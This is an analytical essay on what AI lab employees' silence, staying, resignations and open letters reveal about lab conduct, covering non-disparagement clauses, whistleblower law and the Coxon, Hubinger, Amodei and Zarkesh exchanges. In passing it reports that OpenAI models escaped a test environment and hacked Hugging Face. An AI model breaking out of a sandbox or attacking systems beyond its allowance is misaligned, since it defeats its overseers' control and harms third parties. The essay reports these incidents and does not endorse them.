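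How to interpret a departing employee's silence depends on what the employee wants people to believe. Someone who still owns shares in the lab wants the public to think well of it. If they could truthfully say that the lab never skipped a safety test, and could prove it without effort or risk, they would, so their silence is evidence that the lab skipped one. A researcher who wants the public to take AI's dangers seriously would report a skipped test, so their silence is evidence that the lab didn't skip any. Many safety researchers own shares and also want to warn people, so their silence is hard to interpret even when they are free to talk.

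Penalties for speaking make silence much harder to interpret. Suppose that 60 of every 100 researchers who leave a lab with a serious problem have a concern they would like to make public, compared with 10 of every 100 who leave a sound lab. An outsider starts with a 20% belief that the lab has a serious problem. The table shows how much the outsider can learn from one quiet exit, depending on how many of the concerned researchers are willing to speak.

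| Concerned leavers who speak | Quiet exits per 100, serious problem | Quiet exits per 100, sound lab | Likelihood ratio of a quiet exit | Belief in a problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46 | 91 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 50% | 70 | 95 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 10% | 94 | 99 | 0.95 | 19% |

A quiet exit is decent evidence that the lab is sound if nearly everyone with a concern speaks, but almost no evidence either way if hardly anyone does. The penalty makes public complaints rarer, but a complaint is equally informative in all three rows because it is always six times as likely to come from a lab with a problem.

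A leaver's failure to praise the lab isn't necessarily bad news, even though a non-disparagement agreement doesn't forbid praise. Milgrom's argument that silence signals bad news requires claims that the listener can check. A former employee who says that the lab tests its models carefully can't publish the test records to prove it, and anyone can offer general praise whether or not it is true.

The secrecy of OpenAI's agreements did separate harm, because outsiders who thought leavers were free to speak would misread their silence instead of ignoring it. In the example, such an outsider's belief in a serious problem would fall from 20% to 11% after a quiet exit, when it should have fallen only to about 19%. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that the company had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising it. Such widespread silence should have looked odd, because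 even a sound lab that loses hundreds of people should produce a few critics. If it produces almost none, a penalty for speaking is a likelier explanation than universal contentment.

Milgrom's argument applies better to the labs. A lab can free its former staff with an email, as OpenAI did, and has good reason to if it expects little damaging criticism. Keeping the clause is some evidence that the lab fears what people might say. Before May 2024 it was weak evidence, because such terms were standard in severance agreements and few people at the labs had thought about them. That explanation is less plausible now. Google may still have innocent reasons for leaving existing contracts alone, such as slow lawyers or a wish to avoid unfair attacks. But it has already said it won't enforce the clause after people leave, so it would lose very little by deleting it.

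### What the law protects

In 2025, California became the first US state to include protections for AI staff in a law on frontier AI, SB 53. Under the California Labor Code, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. These protections apply if the employee reasonably believes that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

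The protection is narrow in other ways too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected only if they report a violation. The law also applies only to contracts under California law. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably have had no protection for reporting a danger that broke no rule. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

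Most importantly for outsiders, the law protects employees' reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to newspapers or the public. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press, the company must update the employee monthly and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

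These channels may prevent harm, as intended, but they could make public silence less informative. A worried researcher who might once have written an essay can now tell the attorney general instead, and outsiders may not hear about it.

British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety or another listed failure. So Google's lifetime clause could not lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime, but it might still deter a researcher who thinks Google shouldn't sell AI to armies at all. One DeepMind employee doubted the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

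No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment, as one did before the Hugging Face attack, and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because private-sector protections generally cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the warning might not have described any.

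The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It covers current and former employees as well as contractors, and it protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. It does not require the danger to threaten 50 people or $1 billion. Grassley tried to pass it quickly in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

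Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a July vote to start debating the bill went 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate had still not begun by early November, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still discussing what the final version should include at the start of December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and anything that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

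### Whether silence has become more informative

A leaver's silence is probably a little more informative than it was before May 2024, and more so at some labs than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have told most former staff that they can criticise the company, and OpenAI's leavers no longer risk their vested shares by doing so. If a safety researcher now leaves either lab and says nothing, that is slight evidence that they saw nothing terrible, whereas a silent exit from OpenAI in 2023 was almost no evidence of that.

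The change is smaller than the withdrawal of the agreements might suggest, because confidentiality rules and the fear of being unemployable remain. The dismissals at OpenAI can't have made anyone there more willing to speak. At DeepMind in London, people who left before 30 October 2026 had good reason to think Google might enforce a lifetime ban. In the invented table, OpenAI and Anthropic may have moved from the bottom row towards the middle one, but nobody has measured how many concerned leavers stay quiet.

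Former employees can make their silence easier to interpret. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. If one arrived, they could delete the statement, alerting customers without breaking the law by telling them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is named after this practice, the "warrant canary". A leaver can likewise state, while it is true, that no agreement prevents them from criticising the lab. If they then make no complaint, outsiders can give that some weight. If a researcher who has worked at a lab for years won't say whether they are free to criticise it, outsiders should treat their silence as uninformative.

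## What employees who stay tell us

In any given year, most people who work at an AI lab neither resign nor criticise it in public, and labs sometimes cite their support as evidence of good conduct. When Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, accused Altman in 2024 of lying to the board, the new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. An outsider who gives weight to resignations should be willing to give some to the people who stay, though how much depends on why they stayed.

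### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more inclined to complain first. The possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

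A lab researcher with a concern can therefore leave, object inside the company, object publicly while still employed, or keep quiet about it and defend the company. People often try more than one. Turner spent months objecting inside Google before he resigned.

Hirschman noticed that when people leave an organization, complaints from those who remain can weaken. His example was Nigeria's state railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries when the service was bad. The railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, and because the state covered its deficits, their leaving put little pressure on it to improve. At an AI lab, the researchers who care most about safety may also be the first to go. Even if the lab fills their posts, the next person who objects has fewer allies.

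Hirschman also saw that some organisations affect people whether or not they belong to them. Unlike a customer who stops using a bad shop, a researcher who quits a lab still has to live with whatever the lab builds, and so may stay to prevent something worse. Hirschman recognised that people who reason this way will hardly ever decide to leave, because a sensible insider seems more useful as the organisation becomes more dangerous.

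### Why staying is weak evidence of good conduct

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of safety researchers leave a sound lab each year and 10% leave a lab with a serious problem. An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem learns that one particular researcher has stayed. The chance of staying is 90% at a lab with a problem and 95% at a sound one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The outsider's estimate falls from 20% to 19%, whereas the same researcher's departure would have raised it to 33%. Staying is weak evidence in this example because nearly everyone stays at both labs.

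A count of the whole team is more useful, provided the outsider knows what departure rates to expect. If only 2 of 100 researchers left in a year, that would be very reassuring on the figures above. But if the researchers all hold large amounts of unvested equity, and this cuts the departure rates to 1% at a sound lab and 2% at one with a problem, two departures are typical of the lab with the problem.

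| Yearly chance of leaving, sound lab / lab with a problem | Belief after one researcher stays | Belief after 2 of 100 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 1% / 2% | 20% | 27% |

The outsider started at 20% in each case. The 0.5% is too low because the calculation treats the researchers as deciding independently, but in practice they share vesting dates and talk to each other.

Money encourages people to stay at any lab, but the wish to do good from inside may be stronger at a bad one. A researcher may feel obliged to stay at a lab they think is reckless, but can leave one they think is careful without worrying. If enough safety staff think this way, a stable safety team could be slight evidence of a problem, though nobody has measured how common this motive is.

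### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive, Altman, after the board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, they sent the directors a letter demanding that they all resign and reinstate him. The signatories said they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

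The employees had a reasonable grievance. The board had removed their boss, Altman, without warning and replaced him with an outsider over the weekend. Many employees presumably admired him, and nearly all must have wanted the company to survive.

They also stood to lose a lot of money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to close in early December and would almost certainly not go ahead without Altman. An employee with most of their savings in OpenAI shares had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of him.

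Toner later said staff had heard that Altman must return at once or the company would be destroyed, which she called a false choice. She also said that people who had seen him retaliate against critics were afraid to withhold their support. Toner lost her board seat in this dispute, so she has an obvious reason to explain the letter away. But some employees also said they had felt pressure to sign, and a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, according to Wccftech, citing Business Insider. Hundreds of people signed, so the 23 who hadn't were easy to notice.

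The most instructive signature is that of Sutskever, the chief scientist. He had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and had helped to remove him, but he then signed the letter. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). An outsider counting signatures would have recorded him as a supporter, but he resigned six months after signing.

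Taylor's figure is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but almost no evidence about Toner's accusation that Altman had misled the directors. Most employees had never attended a board meeting and couldn't have known whether he had. If 95% would have signed had he been honest with the board, and 90% had he not, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty would be only 1.06. Altman denies being dishonest, and told the court in 2026 that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Taylor also cited a law firm's review, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, but none of those was Toner's main complaint.

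### Saying what the employer would rather you didn't

Criticism of a lab from an employee who owns shares in it counts for more than praise from the same person, because outsiders would expect the praise anyway. Courts apply similar reasoning when they sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a statement that went against the speaker's own interest, on the theory that people seldom invent things that harm them.

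Two Anthropic employees voiced concerns in September 2026. Hubinger called Coxon correct and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one, according to Stanciuc. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks was posting in a personal capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

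Hubinger's statement that the company was trying its best is weak evidence, because almost any employee would say so. His admission that it had no plan is much stronger evidence, because the head of alignment science would know if a plan existed and would have every reason to mention it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone in his position would publicly admit to having no plan if none existed, and a 2% chance that he would say so if one did. The admission would then multiply the odds that no plan exists by 10.

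It is debatable how far the statements went against the speakers' interests. Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab most worried about AI, its chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon, and a sceptic could say that Hubinger and Marks were repeating the company's message. But Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a statement like "We are not clearly on track" could put off investors.

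Neither Hubinger nor Marks endorsed everything Coxon wrote. Coxon had said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was doing its best is in some tension with that, and Marks wrote about developers in general. Their posts confirm Coxon's account of how worried the staff are and support him on the state of the science. They add little about the company's conduct, except that Anthropic had employees who felt able to write such things, which is a point in its favour.

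### Pacing the Frontier

In July, a larger group of employees at frontier AI companies had already signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a short statement warning of a real risk that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it launched, 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and later counts passed 1,300.

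A copy of the launch-day list, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, breaks the signatures down:

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Welcomed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | Agreed that AI may need pacing |
| Google | 191 | No immediate reply |
| Meta | 62 | Declined to comment |

The responses come from Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Another 18 signatories worked elsewhere.

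Most of these people risked very little by signing. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss. A signature from Google or Meta is a slightly better sign of personal conviction, because neither company had visibly approved the letter, though senior people at both had signed. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, including some at each of the four companies. Nearly a quarter is a lot for a letter signed by so many executives, though they may only have disliked publicity.

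The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the drafters for asking the government to prepare the means of slowing AI, which people could support without wanting a slowdown now or agreeing on how bad the risks are. The signatories' comments do differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An outsider therefore can't assume that all 1,134 signatories share Coxon's opinions.

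The signatories also did not accuse any lab of anything. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which describes a bad situation but not how any one company was behaving in it. The letter is therefore strong evidence that alarm was common across the labs, but almost none about which lab was behaving well.

Comparing this letter with one from June 2024 helps to separate employees' alarm from their willingness to speak openly. The 13 current and former employees who signed the 2024 letter, on the right to warn, criticised their employers over confidentiality agreements. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Two years later, the new letter had almost a hundred times as many signatories, and the anonymous share had halved. But executives agreed with the new letter, it didn't target anyone's employer, and it came a week after OpenAI disclosed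 that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Greater openness probably played a part, particularly at Anthropic, whose staff supplied nearly half the names. A letter aimed at the labs themselves would be a better test of that openness.

Shared alarm also explains the Hubinger and Marks posts fairly well. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly severe, from losing control of advanced AI at 10%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is higher, since it has a deadline, but not far from typical in his field. Publishing it under his own name, in reply to a departing colleague, was unusual and suggests an open culture, or at least that he expected one.

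The launch-day list also contains at least six people who later resigned over safety or military work: Coxon, Chughtai, O'Callahan, Josh Engels, Kirsch and Liguori. Hubinger signed the same letter as Coxon but stayed. The two agreed about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about where to work for the next few years, so an outsider who assumes that people who leave are worried and people who stay are content will be wrong about many of them.

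### The cost of dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang in the autumn of 2026 is relevant to how freely its remaining staff can object. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out".

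The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. They had been urging OpenAI to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to the press.

Wang had signed the July letter, as had 329 others at OpenAI by its launch, so signing can't have been what put her job at risk. Employees could safely object through approved channels, in words the company had helped write, but private conversations with outside safety researchers were risky. Employees can't see the evidence that would show whether the three broke the rules or merely annoyed someone. Either way, a cautious employee will talk to outsiders less. Korbak says colleagues have told him they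 are now afraid to raise safety concerns at all. He has a grievance, and nobody has surveyed them, but if he is even partly right, the silence of OpenAI's current staff is weaker evidence that they are content than it was in the summer.

### Satisfaction, money or like-mindedness

If few people leave a lab and those who stay speak well of it, they may be satisfied because the lab behaves well. They may also be waiting for their shares, or the lab may have hired people who already agreed with it.

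Amodei has written that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. He says rivals then take more interest in the practice. If so, Anthropic's recruiting has improved other labs. But it also selects people who already approve of the company's practices, so their approval a year later shows mainly that nothing has changed their minds.

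That is still informative, because they could have been disappointed. But fast growth makes it hard to tell whether anyone has been. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have serious doubts about it. In a year, a quarter of the doubters leave, along with 5% of everyone else. The lab hires until it has 2,000 employees, and 5% of the new hires have serious doubts. The number of doubters is still about 200, but their share of the staff has fallen from 20% to 10%. An employee survey would show a marked rise in confidence even if the lab's conduct hadn't changed.

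Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 two years later, so at least four in five of its staff had been there for two years or less. Such employees have had little time to grow disillusioned, and many probably hold unvested shares.

Shared beliefs can also be correct. If people who were worried about AI joined Anthropic, looked closely at it and stayed, they may know something that its critics don't. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that helped organise the July letter, listed nine Anthropic actions that he said undermined its commitments to safety. Amodei replied that the steps the company had taken for safety at commercial cost far outweighed them. Employees can see more of that record than Calvin can. But they have also spent their days among colleagues who mostly accept Amodei's view of it, which can lead to motivated reasoning,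 a danger Zarkesh's letter raises.

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic says its mission and focus help it attract and retain leading researchers. A company selling shares has a reason to say this, though it may be true. An outsider could test the claim by watching whether employees stay once they can sell their shares. Insiders at a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before selling. Until then, their shares give them a reason to stay and perhaps to keep quiet, as studies of stock options in other industries suggest. If Anthropic's safety researchers are still there at the end of 2027, and rich enough to leave, that will be better evidence of their confidence in the company than their presence in 2026.

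## Disagreement over strategy and charges of misconduct

Hubinger and Coxon agreed about how dangerous AI could become, although one stayed at Anthropic and the other resigned. A researcher can predict a catastrophe, or call a company reckless, without alleging that anyone there lied or broke a rule. Only a few of their sentences are about how the company behaves, and an outsider judging its conduct has to look for those.

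### Five kinds of claim

Leavers' claims about a lab fall into roughly five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What follows about conduct, if it is true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Coxon: AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Nothing directly | Examine the argument, or wait |
| Value judgement | Coxon: joining the race to superintelligence is a "hubristic gamble" | Depends on the speaker's standard | Ask what the lab would have to change |
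| First-hand report of fact | Kokotajlo: OpenAI's exit paperwork put his vested equity at risk | Depends on the fact | Documents and other witnesses |
| Broken commitment | Turner: Google's 2018 weapons pledge "appears broken" | Misconduct | Compare the wording with what the lab did |
| Illegality | Balaji: OpenAI's use of web material broke copyright law | Misconduct | A court or regulator |

Even a correct forecast about AI is not evidence of how a particular lab has behaved. A forecast about the lab's own future behaviour is closer to a charge of misconduct, but nobody can confirm it yet.

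Two people can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about whether it is responsible, because they may be judging it by different, unstated standards. Asking what the lab would have to do to earn a better verdict can clarify a speaker's standard. Someone who answers "test each model for another month" is criticising the lab's conduct, while someone who answers "stop building models" objects to the whole industry.

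First-hand reports can help a lab as well as hurt it. Charges that a lab broke a commitment are often the easiest to assess without trusting the departing researcher, because the promise and the act may both be public. The difficulty is usually in interpreting the promise's wording, such as "support" in Google's weapons pledge.

An accusation of illegal conduct is the most serious charge, and people who resign rarely make it. Anyone who does should be able to name the law they think was broken. A court can then rule on the claim, though slowly, and companies often settle before a final judgment. Making this charge also affects the person's own legal protection, because SB 53 protects staff outside risk work only if they report a violation.

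Departing researchers often make several kinds of claim in one sentence. When Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he was both judging the lab's priorities and reporting what he had seen as the head of a safety team.

### Questions to ask of a statement

An outsider can decide how much weight to give a statement by asking whether it describes a specific event, whether the speaker witnessed that event, whether the company disputes the account, and whether the statement would still be a complaint if every lab behaved the same way.

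A departing researcher who describes a specific event can be proved wrong. Sharma described none when he wrote that Anthropic's staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most, so no colleague could contradict him. Turner named a promise, the people who made it and the deal that followed. Confidentiality agreements may explain why some departing researchers are vague, but outsiders still can't check vague claims.

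Hearsay weakens a claim more than people tend to assume. In the earlier example, a witness with nothing to gain would report a shortened safety test 50% of the time if it had happened and 5% of the time if it had not. That likelihood ratio of 10 raised an outsider's belief in the claim from 20% to 71%. Now suppose a departing researcher only heard the claim from such a witness. The researcher always passes on what they think they heard, but when the witness has not reported a shortened test, they mistake ordinary grumbling for such a report 5% of the time. The researcher would then report a shortened test about 52.5% of the time if it had happened and 9.75% if it had not. The likelihood ratio falls to 5.4, so the outsider's belief should rise only to 57%.

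A company's reply is useful if it answers the claim. The open letter of June 2024 said that confidentiality agreements stopped AI workers from voicing concerns. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. This response neither confirmed nor denied the claim about the agreements. Altman's apology over the exit agreements was far more informative, since he conceded that the threat had been in OpenAI's documents.

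A researcher may resign over a complaint about one lab or about the whole industry. If managers lied to their staff, the staff would have a complaint against them even if managers at every other lab lied too. A researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet has a complaint that applies equally to every lab trying to build it, so their resignation is poor evidence that their own employer is worse than the others.

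### What Coxon said about Anthropic's conduct

Coxon's September statements cover three of the five kinds. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces most of his thread and several remarks from interviews. The comments on cutting corners come from Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

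| What Coxon said | Kind | What it shows about Anthropic's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already" | Forecast | Nothing |
| Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | Value judgement | Depends on his standard |
| Colleagues at Anthropic called this period "crunch time" | First-hand report | Staff take the danger seriously |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | First-hand report | Possible deception, if the gap is large |
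| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | First-hand report | Favourable |
| "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" | Forecast | Nothing yet |

According to the Greek news site Reporter, which relayed his interview with the Wall Street Journal, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. By that standard, a lab that tested its models perfectly would still be irresponsible if it kept racing, so his verdict does not help an outsider tell a careful lab from a careless one.

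Coxon wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed "no one else will act responsibly" and so had to win the race themselves. His criticism of Anthropic is about its strategy, which the company holds openly.

Coxon's remark about executives comes closest to a charge of misconduct, because deceiving the public would be misconduct. However, he named nobody, and choosing sensible-sounding words for a newspaper is not the same as lying to it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file before going public. If a former employee could show that executives privately believed something much worse than they told investors, that would be a specific allegation, possibly of illegality, but Coxon has not made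 one like it.

His statement that he had seen no compromise on safety also has limits, because he saw little of the safety teams in his job. His evidence is good on how his colleagues talked but weaker on whether those teams did everything they were supposed to do.

Anthropic did not dispute that AI is dangerous. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger. He had written that Anthropic's own Risk Report acknowledged the concern but rated present models as unlikely to gain such power. Coxon agrees about present models, and told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

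### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered Coxon in a CNN interview on 13 September, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player when he left. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, Amodei added that Coxon was objecting to how fast the whole industry was moving and "wasn't calling out to us."

This is a generous reading of a thread in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon may have praised Anthropic elsewhere in the words Amodei used, and his interviews support the gist. But Amodei left out that when Coxon criticized the industry's race, he also criticized Anthropic's reason for taking part in it.

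In the same interview, Amodei declined to give a single probability of disaster. He said the chance was very low if the industry took the right paths and could be higher than 10% if it took the wrong ones. This is compatible with Hubinger's figure. For example, a 70% chance of taking the right path, with a 1% risk, and a 30% chance of taking the wrong one, with a 31% risk, give an overall risk of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 31% = 10%. Amodei's point was that people can change which path they take.

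Amodei gave his fuller position, without naming Coxon, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published the day before the interview. He wrote that two developments had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. AI had begun helping to build its successors, a process he said "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He asked every frontier company to treat the attack as though it had happened to them, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

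Amodei and Coxon describe the danger in much the same way but disagree about the remedy. Coxon suggested that stopping the race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now that researchers can learn from current models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

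They also disagree about whether Anthropic should be in the race at all. Coxon wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei is also uneasy about private control, and said that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. But he told CNN that if careful developers go too slowly, the wrong people will end up in charge, so he thinks Anthropic should keep building while it argues for rules. Coxon left because he no longer accepted that argument.

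paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a developer's blog post, concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) was more measured. It pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators, whereas actual slowing depended on other companies and governments. One obstacle was competition law, since Amodei thought rival labs would need an exemption from the US government before they could agree on limits.

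Both criticisms were reasonable in September, but later events have weakened paddo's. By late November, Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, according to Zarkesh, who was criticising the company at the time. Neither step is a ban, but both require sacrifice.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would accept such a pause, he and Coxon differ mainly over what governments can be persuaded to do. If he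 wouldn't, they differ over whether anyone knows how to build powerful AI safely, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence weakens Amodei's case much more.

### Zarkesh and the case for staying ahead

Zarkesh's letter deals with the belief, which Coxon summarised in one post, that Anthropic must lead because others can't be trusted to. Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, argues that sincere people can reason their way from that belief to decisions they would once have rejected. He does not accuse the company of hypocrisy.

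The altruistic case for staying ahead can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a careful lab has a 25% chance of leading the field if it holds back and a 50% chance if it races. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab leads and higher if a rival does. Racing also leaves everyone less time, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins.

| Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk if the careful lab holds back | Overall risk if it races |
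|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 32.5% | 30% |

The careful lab should race only if it thinks a rival taking the lead would carry a risk of more than 30%, at least three times its own. Its decision depends on how risky it thinks other companies are, which is often what it knows least about.

Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic a reason to hold a low opinion of its rivals. He writes that the more charitably its staff judge rivals, the harder it is for the staff to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds. He describes the same pressure on individuals, since people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may do harm.

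He says this reasoning changed the company's strategy in stages. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

He names two safety policies that Anthropic backed away from. One was its pledge to pause, and the other was its decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which a company doesn't keep a customer's data after processing it. Presumably Anthropic wanted the data to help it detect misuse, and customers objected. Anyone can verify that both policies changed. Zarkesh's claim that competition was the reason is harder to verify because he doesn't cite a meeting or message in which anyone said so, though as an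 employee he may well have heard such conversations.

Zarkesh also blames Anthropic for pushing the frontier, which he says put pressure on OpenAI and Google and helped Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. He says its hostility towards competitors and China also made cooperation harder. He thinks Anthropic has weakened its own method of influence, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which the company sets a good example and market pressure makes others follow. Zarkesh wrote that it is difficult to lead by example when you have "alienated the people you are trying to influence", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

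Amodei disputes much of this. He wrote in November that "race to the top" does not mean sprinting to build the technology before careless developers do, and that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He admitted that leading the field speeds it up, and said in a footnote that a company can still set an example to some extent from behind. If Anthropic could have nearly as much influence from second place, it would have much less reason to race for first. Amodei thinks its influence would be weaker there but does not say by how much.

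Zarkesh gives Anthropic plenty of credit, including for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its decision to admit outside evaluators. This makes his criticism more believable.

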